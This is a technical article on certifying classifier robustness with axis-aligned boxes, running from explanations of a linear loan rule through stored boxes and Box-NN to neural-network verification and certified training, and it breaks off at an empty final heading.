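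Whether a fixed decision is harmful depends on who wants to change it. Lawless and colleagues note that in content moderation, a fixed decision can stop malicious users from evading detection.

### Dependence between features

Ranges allow every combination of the values in them, although real features often depend on each other. Suppose the bank never considers applications from people whose debt exceeds their income. The explanation for our applicant can then omit debt, because someone with an income of 0.6 can have a debt of at most 0.6 and scores at least 1.8 − 0.6 − 1 = 0.2. An income of at least 0.5 is even enough for approval by itself. Without this constraint, the explanation also has to cover applications that the bank would never consider, so its ranges are narrower than necessary. Izza and colleagues mention proposals to include such constraints in explanations. The guarantee then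 holds only if the constraint does, so it no longer covers a typing error that makes the debt larger than the income.

A second objection is that separate ranges cannot express trade-offs between features, such as the bank letting a higher income compensate for a higher debt. Kolárik and colleagues make this objection to interval explanations in general and favour what they call space explanations. A space explanation can be any logical formula that guarantees the class, including one with weighted sums of features. Their method starts from a proof that no input satisfying the current explanation receives another class, then uses Craig interpolation to extract a more general condition from the proof.

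In one example, a small network takes three features, each between 0 and 4. An explanation by ranges guarantees the predicted class by requiring the first feature to be at least 1 and the third to be at least 3, which covers 19% of the domain. Requiring these two features to add up to at least 4 also guarantees the class and covers 50% of the domain.

For the loan rule, one such formula is "three times income minus debt is at least 1". It guarantees approval for any level of savings and covers half the domain, whereas a box that leaves savings free can cover at most a third. The most general formula is the classifier's own inequality, which covers every approved applicant but gives the bank no new information.

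Kolárik and colleagues acknowledge that more general formulas are often harder to read. With three features, this hardly matters, because a clerk can check a weighted sum with a calculator. With hundreds of features, a few ranges are much easier to check and to explain to an applicant than a weighted sum, if the explanation leaves most features free to take any value.

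## Covering the decision region with boxes computed in advance

Most of the boxes so far were each computed for one applicant. The bank could instead compute a few boxes once, anywhere in the approval region, and store them. When an application arrives, a clerk looks for a stored box that contains it. If there is one, the bank approves the application. The clerk can then read off a certified radius, which is the distance from the application to the nearest wall of the box, ignoring walls on the edge of the domain because no application can cross them. A change no larger than this radius keeps the application inside the box.

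The clerk doesn't need the weights, and different people or devices can check different features without exchanging their values. *A Decentralized Event-Based Approach for Robust Model Predictive Control* (Sharifi Kolarijani, Bregman and colleagues, 2019) uses boxes this way for industrial plants with wireless sensors. The controller predicts the plant's state for several time steps, computes a box around each predicted state and sends each sensor the range for its own reading. To save energy, the sensors report only when a reading leaves its range.

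### The largest cube

A natural first box to store is the largest cube that fits anywhere in the decision region. Write the region as a list of inequalities a·x ≤ b, including the limits of the domain, and describe the cube by its lowest corner z and its side length s. The left-hand side of an inequality is largest at the corner where every feature with a positive coefficient has increased by s. The cube therefore satisfies the inequality everywhere if

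a·z + s · (sum of the positive entries of a) ≤ b.

This is linear in z and s, so a linear programme can find the largest s. The approval rule in this form is −3x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ ≤ −1, and only debt has a positive coefficient. The constraint is therefore −3z₁ − 2z₂ + z₃ + s ≤ −1, and the domain adds the conditions that z_i is at least 0 and z_i + s at most 1. The solution is s = 2/3 with z = (1/3, 1/3, 0), which gives the cube

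income from 1/3 to 1, savings from 1/3 to 1, debt from 0 to 2/3.

Our applicant at (0.6, 0.05, 0.5) has too little in savings to be in this cube, so the cube gives no information about that application. An applicant at (0.6, 0.5, 0.5) is inside it. The distances from this point to the three relevant walls are 0.267 for income and 0.167 for both savings and debt, so the cube certifies a radius of 0.167. The exact radius is 1.3/6 ≈ 0.217.

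The difference between the two has a simple explanation. The worst corner of the cube scores exactly zero, so moving from the applicant to that corner uses up the whole margin. If d_i is the distance to the harmful wall of feature i, then

m = |w₁|d₁ + |w₂|d₂ + … + |w_d|d_d.

Ignoring the domain, the exact radius is the margin divided by the sum of the absolute weights. This radius is therefore a weighted average of the distances to the harmful walls, here (3 · 0.267 + 2 · 0.167 + 0.167)/6 = 0.217, while the cube certifies only the smallest distance, 0.167. The same is true of any box whose worst corner lies on the boundary. Such a box certifies the exact radius for inputs that are equally far from all its harmful walls, but it can certify a much smaller one for other inputs.

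Sharifi Kolarijani and colleagues use a more general version of the linear programme that finds the largest box with given proportions. They choose the proportions by finding the longest line segment in the region parallel to each axis, which takes one more linear programme per feature. They take both programmes from *Inner and outer approximations of polytopes using boxes* (Torrisi, Filippi and Bemporad, 2004) and add conditions that keep a given point inside the box. In the approval region, the longest segment parallel to each axis has length 1, so this method also returns the cube.

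### The box of largest volume

If the proportions are free, we can look for the box with the largest volume. Behroozi (2020), in *Largest Inscribed Rectangles in Geometric Convex Sets*, treats this problem for convex regions in any number of dimensions. A direct formulation would require all 2^d corners of the box to satisfy every inequality. As in the corner test, one corner per inequality is enough. With lower limits l_i and upper limits u_i, the problem is to

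maximise log(u₁ − l₁) + … + log(u_d − l_d), subject to a⁺·u − a⁻·l ≤ b for every inequality,

where a⁺ contains the positive entries of a, and a⁻ contains the absolute values of the negative ones. The objective is concave and the constraints are linear, so any local maximum is also the global one.

Behroozi solves it with a logarithmic barrier method. The method removes the constraints and instead adds a penalty that grows without limit as the box approaches a face of the region. It finds the best box under this penalty with Newton's method, gives the volume more weight relative to the penalty, and starts again from the box it has just found. As the weight on volume increases, the boxes converge to the largest one. With n inequalities and a desired accuracy ε, the running time grows at most as

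(d³ + d²n) · √n · log(n/ε).

A two-class rule with limits on each of its d features has 2d + 1 inequalities, so the time grows roughly as d to the power 3.5. Behroozi says that such methods usually need far fewer steps in practice than this bound implies.

For a two-class rule, we can also find the box by hand with the procedure from the symmetric case, which divides the margin equally and stops each feature at the edge of the domain. This time we start from the best possible application, with full income, full savings and no debt. It scores 4, so each feature gets 4/3. Debt can use only 1, because it cannot rise above 1, and income and savings get 1.5 each. The box therefore extends by 1.5/3 = 0.5 in income and 1.5/2 = 0.75 in savings:

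income from 0.5 to 1, savings from 0.25 to 1, any debt.

This box has a volume of 0.375, compared with 0.296 for the cube. It covers 47% of the approval region, which has a volume of 29/36, or about 0.806. But for the person at (0.6, 0.5, 0.5), it certifies only 0.1, because the income wall is now closer. Our original applicant is outside this box too.

One box can cover much less of the region if the region is long and runs diagonally. Suppose the bank accepts a declared income only if it differs by at most 0.05 from the income on the applicant's tax return. With both figures between 0 and 1, the accepted pairs form a diagonal band with an area of 0.0975. The width and height of a box inside the band can add up to at most 0.1, so the largest box has an area of 0.0025 and covers less than 3% of the band. A rectangle turned by 45 degrees would cover nearly all of it. Behroozi cites a result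 that the largest rectangle at any angle fills at least half of a convex polygon, and gives a method for finding that rectangle. But the sides of a tilted rectangle are not limits on single features, so a clerk would have to compute weighted sums again.

### Filling the region with adjacent boxes

In a talk with the same title as their article, Torrisi, Bemporad and Filippi approximate a polytope (a bounded polyhedron) with two collections of adjacent boxes. The union of the first lies inside the polytope, and the union of the second contains it. They want a small error in volume and few boxes, but these aims conflict. Their method builds the collections recursively and can produce both in the same run.

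The approval region can illustrate how a recursion of this kind works from the inside. We start with the box of largest volume. Extending its income wall across the whole domain, and then its savings wall across the part with higher incomes, cuts what is left into two smaller polyhedra, one with incomes below 0.5 and one with higher incomes but savings below 0.25. We then place the largest box in each of these, cut up the remainder in the same way, and repeat. These are the first three boxes and one of those from the next round:

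| Box | Income | Savings | Debt | Share of the approval region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 to 1 | 1/4 to 1 | any | 46.6% |
| 2 | 2/9 to 1/2 | 7/12 to 1 | 0 to 5/6 | 12.0% |
| 3 | 2/3 to 1 | 0 to 1/4 | any | 10.3% |
| 4 | 1/2 to 2/3 | 0 to 1/4 | 0 to 1/2 | 2.6% |

The first round produces one box, the second adds two, the third adds four and the fourth adds nine. The boxes cover 47% of the region after the first round, then 69%, 80% and 87%. The number of pieces grows because each wall of a box that is not on the edge of its piece cuts off a new piece, so with d features one piece can leave up to d new ones. Most of the later boxes are tiny and lie close to the boundary.

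Boxes cannot exactly fill the space under a slanted plane, so the recursion never covers the whole region and needs a stopping rule. *PolyAR* (2021), a solver for polynomial inequalities, uses Behroozi's programme to place boxes inside polytopes on which the sign of a polynomial is known. It keeps splitting any region where the sign is undecided as long as the region's volume is above a threshold. A bank could also stop when the boxes contain enough of its past applicants, which is more useful if applicants are concentrated in one part of the domain.

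If the boxes in the outer collection together contain the whole approval region, the bank refuses every application outside them. One can also place boxes directly in the refusal region. The largest such box contains everyone with an income below 2/9, savings below 1/3 and a debt above 1/3, and it covers 25% of that region. With boxes on both sides of the boundary, a clerk can identify applications that the bank certainly approves or refuses, and has to compute the score only for the rest.

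### Inputs near a shared wall

Our applicant at (0.6, 0.05, 0.5) lies in box 4, so we can confirm the approval from the stored boxes. But the applicant's debt of 0.5 equals the box's upper bound, so the certified radius is zero, although the exact radius is 0.075.

Adjacent boxes can also certify a radius much smaller than the exact one for applicants far from the decision boundary. For example, an applicant with a high income and little debt, at (0.9, 0.26, 0.1), has a score of 2.12 and an exact radius within the domain of 0.4. The applicant is in box 1, only 0.01 above the wall at savings of 0.25, so the box certifies a radius of 0.01. The bank also approves applicants in box 3, just below that wall. The wall exists only because the recursion cut the region there. Adding more boxes covers more applicants but does not remove this wall, and it creates new walls elsewhere.

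One remedy is to check whether a cube around the applicant lies inside the union of the boxes, even if no single box contains it. Below the wall, box 3 requires an income of at least 2/3, so boxes 1 and 3 together contain every cube around this applicant up to a half-width of 0.9 − 0.667 = 0.233. A program can check this by removing the boxes from the cube one at a time and seeing whether anything remains. This works for a few boxes, but each removal can split what remains into several pieces. With many boxes and features, the problem is hard in general. If every feature has only two relevant values, each box corresponds to a combination of conditions on the features, and checking whether the boxes cover the cube amounts to checking whether a logical formula is always true. No known algorithm does this efficiently in every case.

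For a two-class rule, an easier remedy is to move each box's harmless walls out to the edge of the domain, as before. Box 3 becomes "income at least 2/3", with any savings and debt. Box 4 becomes "income at least 0.5 and debt at most 0.5", which is the rule that Onestep found when it started with income. The boxes now overlap, and the certified radius is the largest radius given by any box that contains the applicant. The applicant at (0.9, 0.26, 0.1) is 0.4 from both walls of the extended box 4, so the certified radius is 0.4, which equals the exact radius.

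This remedy requires only the signs of the weights, which a bank might be willing to publish even if it keeps the weights secret. It is less effective with several classes, because a direction that is harmless for one rival may be harmful for another. Each wall can then move only until the box reaches the face for some rival. The remedy also doesn't help our original applicant, whose debt is still on a wall in a harmful direction. Storing the box from Twostep, with an income of at least 0.525 and a debt of at most 0.575, would give this applicant the full 0.075.

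If the bank knows in advance which radius it wants to certify, it can choose how much the boxes overlap. A change of at most 0.05 per feature lowers the score by at most 0.3. The bank can fill the region of applicants who score at least 0.3 with adjacent boxes, then widen every box by 0.05 in each direction. The widened boxes still lie inside the approval region, and everyone in one of the original boxes has a certified radius of at least 0.05, even next to a wall. The same method works with several classes if the margin over every other class is large enough. Applicants outside the original boxes may get no certificate, including some whose exact radius is above 0.05.

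### The cost of many features

The loan rule has only three features, and a few boxes cover most of its approval region. With more features, the share of the region that one box can cover falls very quickly.

Suppose a rule adds up n risk scores, each between 0 and 1, and approves if the total is at most 1. Its approval region is the standard simplex, which has a volume of 1/n!. The largest box inside it sets an upper limit for each score, and these limits can add up to at most 1. Their product is largest when they are all 1/n, so the volume of the box is 1/nⁿ and its share of the region is

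n!/nⁿ.

This is 1/2 for two features, 2/9 for three and about 0.00036 for ten. The simplex is a small corner of the domain, but the largest box also covers little of the approval region when the rule is less strict. If the bank approves every total up to n/2, it approves half the domain. The largest box then requires every score to be at most 1/2, and it covers 1/2^(n−1) of the approval region, or about 0.002 for ten features.

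More boxes help a lot in the plane. For two risk scores, the region is a triangle. Divide the range of the first score into k + 1 equal strips, and in each strip except the last put a column as tall as the triangle allows. Column j has a width of 1/(k + 1) and a height of 1 − j/(k + 1), so the columns have a total area of k/(2(k + 1)). The triangle has an area of 1/2, so k columns cover

k/(k + 1)

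of it. One column covers half, nine cover 90% and 99 cover 99%. To halve the uncovered part, one needs about twice as many columns.

With n features, the columns stand on a grid over n − 1 of them. Halving the uncovered part requires a grid about twice as fine in each of these features, and therefore 2^(n−1) times as many columns, or 512 times as many for ten features. A cleverer arrangement could use fewer boxes than an even grid, but if ten features all matter, covering even a modest share of the region would still take a very large number.

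The radius that a stored box certifies also shrinks relative to the exact radius as the number of features d grows. Suppose a cube with side s has its worst corner on the boundary, and inputs are spread evenly over the cube. The exact radius is a weighted average of the distances to the harmful walls, so its mean is s/2 if we ignore the domain. The certified radius is the smallest of these d independent distances, so its mean is s/(d + 1). The mean certified radius is therefore 2/(d + 1) of the mean exact radius, which is half with three features, 18% with ten and 2% with a hundred. The fraction falls because an input with many features is almost always close to at least one wall.

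These calculations depend on the number of features with a substantial weight, not the total number of features. A box can span the whole domain of a feature with almost no weight, and the walls in that direction then don't matter. A rule with a hundred features, of which only three have a substantial weight, therefore behaves much like the loan rule. For a rule that uses all its features, such as one that adds up the pixels of an image, stored boxes are impractical and the exact formula is far better.

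### Defining the classifier by boxes

The boxes lose volume because they approximate a slanted boundary. A different approach is to drop the linear rule and let the boxes determine the class. Pal, Vidal and Sulam (2024) propose such a classifier for images, called Box-NN, in *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization*. Each stored box has a range for every pixel and belongs to one class. An image gets the class of the nearest box, even if it lies outside all of them.

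Box-NN is meant to certify decisions against an attacker who can change a few pixels by any amount. It measures the distance from an image to a box as the number of pixels whose values lie outside the box's ranges. This is also the smallest number of pixels one would have to change to move the image into the box. The distance to the nearest wall doesn't help against this attacker, because changing a single pixel can move the image past any wall that is not on the edge of the domain.

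Let d₁ be the distance to the nearest box, and d₂ the distance to the nearest box of any other class. Changing one pixel can increase d₁ by at most 1 and reduce d₂ by at most 1, so it reduces the difference between them by at most 2. The decision therefore stays the same if the number of changed pixels is less than

(d₂ − d₁)/2.

For example, if an image is 5 pixels from a box for the digit 3 and 32 pixels from the nearest box for any other digit, the limit is 13.5, so changing any 13 pixels leaves the decision as it was.

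This certificate doesn't approximate the decision region, but it can still be conservative. Suppose there are three pixels and two boxes, the first allowing values from 0 to 0.6 for each pixel and the second allowing 0.5 to 0.6. An image with all three pixels at 0.1 has d₁ = 0 and d₂ = 3, so the certificate covers only one changed pixel. But the second box's range lies within the first's, so a single change can move a pixel out of the first box's range or into the second's, but not both. The decision therefore survives any two changes.

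Pal and colleagues learn the boxes from data. They begin with boxes that extend by 0.1 in each direction around randomly chosen training images, then move the walls by gradient descent to increase the certified radius on the training set. A count of pixels does not change when a wall moves slightly, so it provides no gradient. During training, they replace it with the total amount by which the pixels lie outside their ranges. They also replace the distance to the nearest box with a smooth average that gives the nearest boxes the most weight, since otherwise each step would adjust only a few boxes. (One printed formula for the training objective subtracts d₂ from d₁, which has the wrong sign. The theorem has the correct order.)

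Box-NN was compared with earlier methods by median certified radius, the largest number of changed pixels at which certified accuracy is still at least 50%. On MNIST, the radius was 13 pixels for Box-NN, less than 2% of the 784 pixels in an image, and between 8 and 12 for the best versions of earlier methods. On Fashion-MNIST, it was 22 pixels for Box-NN and 16 for the one earlier method tested. The earlier methods classify many partial copies of an image and take a vote. Some of their certificates hold only with a stated confidence, whereas Box-NN's certificates are deterministic.

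The figures for Box-NN may be one pixel too high. The theorem requires the number of changed pixels to be strictly less than (d₂ − d₁)/2, but the formula for certified accuracy also counts images where the two are equal. An attacker may then be able to produce a tie between two classes.

Box-NN had a higher median radius, but some of the earlier methods had a higher certified accuracy when the attacker could change only a few pixels. Pal and colleagues describe this as trading accuracy on unaltered images for robustness to larger changes. They also report that good boxes are harder to learn on more complicated images, which they attribute mainly to the requirement that the boxes be parallel to the axes.

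They offer a theoretical argument for why boxes should suit such data. Suppose some classifier is both correct and robust to changes of up to ε pixels on a share 1 − δ of all images, each with n pixels. Then for at least one class, a share of at least 1 − δ of its images must lie in a set with a volume of at most

C · exp(−ε²/n),

where C is a constant of at least 1 that depends on the classifier. Conversely, if the images of each class are concentrated in a set, and these sets are far enough apart, a robust classifier exists. Box-NN replaces these sets, which may have complicated shapes, with boxes.

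However, the first result requires very little concentration at the radii Box-NN reaches. For 13 changed pixels out of 784, the exponential factor is 0.81, so even with C = 1 the images could be spread over four-fifths of the domain. The factor falls to 0.01 only at about 60 pixels. The main evidence for using boxes on these datasets is therefore the measured radii.

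## How box certificates carry over to neural networks

The corner test works because each feature adds its own term to the score, which is not true of a neural network. The network consists of layers of neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs, as the bank's rule does, and then applies a nonlinear function. The most common one, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. Each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs, and the last layer computes the class scores. This makes the lowest score in a box much harder to find, so many methods compute bounds on it instead.

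A small change turns the loan rule into such a network. Suppose the bank gives no extra points for income above 0.62. The score becomes

3x₁ + 2x₂ − x₃ − 1 − 3 max(0, x₁ − 0.62),

where the last term comes from a ReLU neuron that takes back the points for any income above the cap. Our applicant at (0.6, 0.05, 0.5) is below the cap and still scores 0.4. A lower income still never raises the score, so the worst corner of a cube is the same as before. If we ignore the limits of the domain, the exact radius is therefore still 0.4/6 = 0.067. Methods for large networks cannot rely on such shortcuts, and some of them certify a smaller radius even for this tiny network.

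### Inner and outer boxes

If the decision is the same everywhere in a box around an applicant, the box lies inside the decision region and is called an inner box. Neural-network verification also uses outer boxes, which contain every value a layer can produce for inputs in a given set. An outer box may be larger than necessary but not too small, the reverse of an inner box, which may be smaller than necessary but must not extend outside the decision region.

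Many methods use both inner and outer boxes. To test an inner box, they compute an outer box containing all the scores the network gives to inputs in the inner box. If the original class has the highest score everywhere in the outer box, the inner box is safe. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the outer box may contain scores that no input in the inner box produces. Liu, Tomioka and Cevher check their non-uniform inner boxes this way, using outer bounds on the scores.

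Testing many inputs gives output ranges that are too narrow, so treating them as an outer box is unsound. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on an annual contest in which one entrant, SobolBox, worked this way. It searches for a network's most extreme outputs and reports a property as proved if the outputs it finds do not violate it. Its developer describes such results as "high-confidence but unsound". On a benchmark of 21 cases, SobolBox gave 19 correct answers and two wrong ones, and it lost more points in penalties than it gained from the correct answers.

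An input box can also be an outer approximation of the changes of interest. One benchmark in the contest tests networks that classify sentences, each given as 30 numbers, for example to detect whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. For each sentence, the benchmark's developers generated variants with the same meaning and took the smallest box that contained them all. If the network gives the right class everywhere in the box, it classifies all those variants correctly. But a counterexample in the box may not correspond to any sentence. The two leading programs settled all 1,080 cases and found counterexamples in 662 of them, but that count may overstate how often rewording a sentence changes the decision.

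### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation takes the least computation of any method for finding an outer box. It works through the network one layer at a time, starting with a lower and an upper bound for each input. For each neuron, it finds the lowest and highest possible weighted sums and applies ReLU to both. The results are the bounds for the next layer's inputs. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) describes the final box as an over-approximation of the possible outputs.

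For a single linear output, the interval is exact, because its ends are the scores at the worst and best corners. With several layers, the interval can be much too wide. Suppose x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and the first layer computes z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, without ReLU. Interval propagation correctly gives [−2, 2] for both. If the next layer adds z₁ and z₂, interval propagation gives [−4, 4], but z₁ + z₂ equals 2x₁, so the true range is [−2, 2]. The sum could reach 4 only if z₁ and z₂ were both 2, which would require x₂ to be 1 and −1 at the same time.

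The error from interval propagation can grow with every layer. If two inputs each range from −1 to 1, and each of ten layers computes the sum and the difference of the previous layer's two values, the final values range from −32 to 32, but interval propagation gives −1,024 to 1,024.

The same thing happens in the loan network. In a cube of half-width 0.06, the lowest income is 0.54 and the highest is 0.66. Interval propagation combines the lowest income with the neuron's highest output, 0.04, which only the highest income produces. Its lower bound on the score is 0.4 − 6 · 0.06 − 3 · 0.04 = −0.08, although the true minimum is 0.04. The largest cube it can certify has a half-width of 0.051, while the true limit is 0.067.

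If there were no ReLU between the layers, one could multiply them out into a single linear rule and apply the corner test. Linear steps can still be merged this way at the end of the network. *Training Provably Robust Models by Polyhedral Envelope Regularization* (Liu, Salzmann and Süsstrunk, 2019) merges the subtraction of two class scores with the last layer, which avoids the precision lost by bounding each score separately, as in the bank's three-outcome example.

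The quality of the bounds therefore depends on how the network is written as well as on the function it computes. ReluSplitter, a tool behind another of the contest's benchmarks, uses this by rewriting a network into one that computes the same function but is harder to verify.

### Bounding the margin with a linear function

Linear relaxation gives tighter bounds because it keeps track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. Wong and Kolter (2018), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, start from a lower bound l and an upper bound u on a neuron's weighted sum h. If l and u have the same sign, ReLU is linear on that interval and needs no approximation. Otherwise, they replace the neuron's output z = max(0, h) with three inequalities:

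z ≥ 0, z ≥ h, z ≤ u(h − l)/(u − l).

These constraints describe a triangle that contains the graph of ReLU between l and u. All the constraints are now linear, so a linear programme can find the lowest margin they allow, which is a lower bound on the true margin.

Solving a linear programme for every input and every rival class would take too long. Wong and Kolter use the dual problem instead, since any of its feasible solutions gives a valid lower bound. One backward pass through a slightly modified network produces such a solution. The same method, applied layer by layer, gives the bounds l and u.

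The calculation in effect replaces each neuron with a straight line. If the neuron lowers the margin, the line must lie above the graph of ReLU, and if it raises the margin, the line must lie below. The result is a linear lower bound,

margin at x′ ≥ U·x′ + p for every x′ in the box,

and the corner test gives its minimum. In the formula that Wong and Kolter derive, the cost of the worst corner appears as the half-width times the sum of the absolute effective weights, just as it does for a linear rule.

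In the loan network with a half-width of 0.06, the neuron's weighted sum x₁ − 0.62 lies between −0.08 and 0.04. The upper line is (x₁ − 0.54)/3, so the neuron takes away at most x₁ − 0.54 points. The score is therefore at least

2x₁ + 2x₂ − x₃ − 0.46.

This is 0.34 for our applicant, and changes of up to 0.06 can lower it by at most 5 · 0.06 = 0.30. The remaining 0.04 is positive, so linear relaxation certifies the cube that interval propagation could not. The bound is exact in this example, but in larger networks the approximation errors add up over many neurons.

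When a neuron raises the margin, the line below the graph can have any slope between 0 and 1. Wong and Kolter fix the slope in advance. Later programs such as α-CROWN optimise their bounds for each case by gradient ascent.

Wong and Kolter also trained networks to have a low worst-case loss according to these bounds. On MNIST, they guaranteed an error rate below 5.8% for changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, compared with 35% for a slightly earlier method limited to two-layer networks. These results were notable in 2018 but have since been surpassed.

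### A radius when the whole cube fails

Testing a cube of fixed size gives only a yes or a no. Suppose we try a half-width of 0.1 for the loan network, which is too large. Linear relaxation gives the lower bound

1.8x₁ + 2x₂ − x₃ − 0.4.

The lower bound on the score is 0.28 for our applicant, but it falls by 0.48 at the worst corner of the cube, so the test fails. But the bound holds throughout the cube, and the score is positive wherever the bound is positive. The applicant is 0.28/4.8 = 0.058 from the plane where the bound reaches zero, so we can still certify a radius of 0.058.

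Liu and colleagues use this idea in their polyhedral envelopes. There is one plane for each rival class, and together these planes enclose a polyhedron. Its intersection with the cube contains no input that changes the decision. If the cube has half-width ε and the nearest plane is at distance d, the certified radius is

min(ε, d).

The minimum is necessary because the bounds hold only inside the cube. When the cube is small, the bounds are tight and ε limits the radius. As the cube grows, the bounds loosen, so the planes move closer to the input and d becomes the limit. The best value of ε lies in between, and for our applicant it equals the exact radius, 0.067.

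Finding this value takes repeated tests, and the envelope can speed up the search. In an ordinary binary search, a failed test at 0.1 shows only that the best value is below 0.1. The envelope also shows that it is above 0.058.

When the features have limited ranges, the distance to a plane needs the same correction as for a linear rule. Liu and colleagues compute it by repeated adjustment, usually in no more than five rounds. Stopping early gives a lower bound on the distance, which is still a valid guarantee, although they call it an upper bound.

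An envelope can also certify boxes with unequal sides, as long as they lie inside both the cube and the polyhedron. The bank's tolerances of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.1 give a box that fits inside the cube of half-width 0.1. Errors within these tolerances lower the linear bound by at most 0.036 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.236, which is less than 0.28, so they cannot reverse the approval.

### The linear pieces of a network

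A ReLU network is linear as long as no neuron switches between zero and positive output. The input space therefore divides into polyhedral pieces, each with its own linear rule. The loan network has two pieces, which meet at an income of 0.62. The piece containing our applicant uses the original loan rule.

Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018) use this structure to certify a decision. They compute the distance from the input to the edge of its piece and, with the exact formula, the distance to the decision boundary of that piece's linear rule. The smaller of the two is a certified radius, and it is exact if it is the distance to the decision boundary. Our applicant is 0.02 from the edge of the piece and 0.067 from the decision boundary, so this method certifies a radius of 0.02.

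Liu and colleagues call such certificates trivial in practice, because the pieces are very small even for robust networks. The method has been more useful for training. Croce and colleagues penalise networks whose training inputs are close to either kind of boundary, and other methods can then certify the resulting networks.

GeoCert, which Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis published in 2019, continues past the edge of the piece. It keeps a list of the faces it has found, sorted by distance from the input, and always examines the nearest one. If that face is part of the decision boundary, its distance is the exact radius. If it only separates two pieces, GeoCert adds the faces of the neighbouring piece to the list and continues.

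For our applicant, GeoCert first reaches the edge at a distance of 0.02. In the neighbouring piece, income no longer affects the score, and the decision boundary is 0.153 away. The nearest remaining face is the decision boundary of the original piece, so GeoCert stops there and returns the exact radius of 0.067. In a large network, GeoCert may have to visit a huge number of pieces before it reaches the decision boundary.

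### Why exact certification is hard

If n neurons can each be zero or positive within a box, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations to consider. The problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case, though some algorithms might avoid checking every combination.

Logical formulas show where the difficulty comes from. Consider the condition "A or B or not C", with 1 for true and 0 for false. It fails only if A and B are 0 and C is 1. The ReLU expression max(0, C − A − B) is 1 in that case and 0 in all others, so a single neuron can detect the failure. The inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, but x − max(0, 2x − 1) is zero only at the two ends of that range, so another neuron can help rule out intermediate values. A network can check a long list of such conditions. Deciding whether some input in the box from 0 to 1 passes all the checks then means deciding whether the whole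 formula can be true, which is known to be a hard problem.

One benchmark in the 2026 contest uses the same idea to test whether verification programs are correct. It has 100 networks built from formulas that have known answers and up to 100 variables each. Four programs solved all 100 networks.

De Palma (2026) explains in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* that exact verifiers typically use branch and bound. They first try to certify the whole box with bounds that take little compute. If that fails, they split the problem, for example into the case where a neuron is zero and the case where it is positive, and try again on each part. Splitting makes the bounds tighter because ReLU is linear in each case.

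In the loan network, one split is enough for interval propagation to certify the cube of half-width 0.06. The score is at least 0.04 when income is at most 0.62, and at least 0.28 when income is higher. Both bounds are positive, so the whole cube is safe. In a network with many neurons, each further split can double the number of cases.

Many problems are easier in practice than the worst case. A well-known set of 186 problems concerns networks with 300 neurons that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. When researchers first tried to solve them, single problems took between seconds and days, and some runs did not finish. Ladner and colleagues report that three programs solved all 186 in 2026, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

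### Changes to a few pixels

Box-NN guards against an attacker who can change only a small number t of pixels, but each by any amount. The smallest box that contains every image the attacker can produce is the whole domain, because any single pixel can take any value. Certifying that box would require the network to give every possible image the same class.

For a linear function, the exact worst case is easy to find when at most t features can change. It is the sum of the t largest score drops that single features can cause by moving to their harmful edges. For the earlier applicant at (0.7, 0.8, 0.5), the three drops are 2.1, 1.6 and 0.5, and the margin is 2.2. No change to a single feature can overturn this approval, but changing income and savings together can. The box would give 4.2, the sum of all three drops, as the worst case even for a single change.

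*Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) uses this calculation in the linear relaxation of a network. It proves that the convex hull of all changes to at most t pixels is the intersection of the domain with the region described earlier, in which each change counts as a fraction of the distance to the domain's edge. That region resembles a ball of the sum norm, stretched differently in each direction. A linear function has the same minimum over a set as over its convex hull, so adding up the t largest drops is also exact for the hull.

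Either part of the intersection alone overestimates the worst case. In one of their examples, a linear function has possible drops of 1.4, 3 and 11.55, and the attacker can change two features. The exact worst case is 3 + 11.55 = 14.55. The box gives the sum of all three drops, 15.95. The stretched ball gives twice the largest drop, 23.1, because it allows one feature to move beyond the edge of the domain.

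With many pixels, the stretched ball has almost the same volume as the convex hull, while the box is far larger. Yet in the experiments with more than four changed pixels, the ball gave worse results than the box. Volume is therefore a poor guide to how useful an outer approximation will be.

The new bounds are usually not enough on their own to certify robustness. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen tested eight networks on 100 images each, allowing one pixel to change. For one MNIST network, the bounds certified 94 of the 97 images that were in fact robust. For the other four MNIST networks, they certified between 0 and 57 of the 93 to 95 robust images. They certified no images for the networks trained on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

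They help more as part of an exact verifier called CoVerD. It chooses sets of pixels so that every combination of t pixels lies in at least one set, and tests each set separately, a search that Box-NN does not need. The original version lets all the pixels in a set vary freely, which gives a box. The new version lets only t of them vary at a time, so it can certify larger sets and needs fewer tests. On the hardest benchmarks for the different networks, this made CoVerD between 1.24 and 7.07 times as fast, with a geometric mean of 3.16. The new version was sometimes slower on problems that both versions solved within minutes.

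### Training networks for certification

The corner test gives the exact worst-case loss of a linear rule, so training can minimize that loss directly. For a network, an attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and interval propagation gives an upper bound. Training on attacks produces fairly accurate networks that resist many attacks but are hard to certify, while training on interval bounds produces networks that are easy to certify but less accurate.

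Interval propagation gives better results in training than tighter upper bounds do, even though its bounds are so loose. Melis and colleagues mention two findings that may explain this. Tighter bounds make the training objective less continuous and therefore harder to minimise, and training with intervals produces networks for which the intervals are fairly tight.

The most successful recent methods combine both bounds, for example by minimising

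(1 − α) · (loss under attack) + α · (loss from interval bounds),

where α lies between 0 and 1. This mixture can be lower than the true worst-case loss, so a low value proves nothing. The certificates come from a verifier after training.

Two methods from 2026 add a teacher, a network already trained to resist attacks. De Palma trains the new network to imitate the teacher's internal features, while Melis and colleagues train it to imitate the teacher's class probabilities. Under the same conditions, Melis and colleagues report up to 5.4 percentage points more certified accuracy than with a feature-based method. De Palma notes that even the best certifiable networks are less accurate than networks trained only on attacks.

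### The state of verification in 2026

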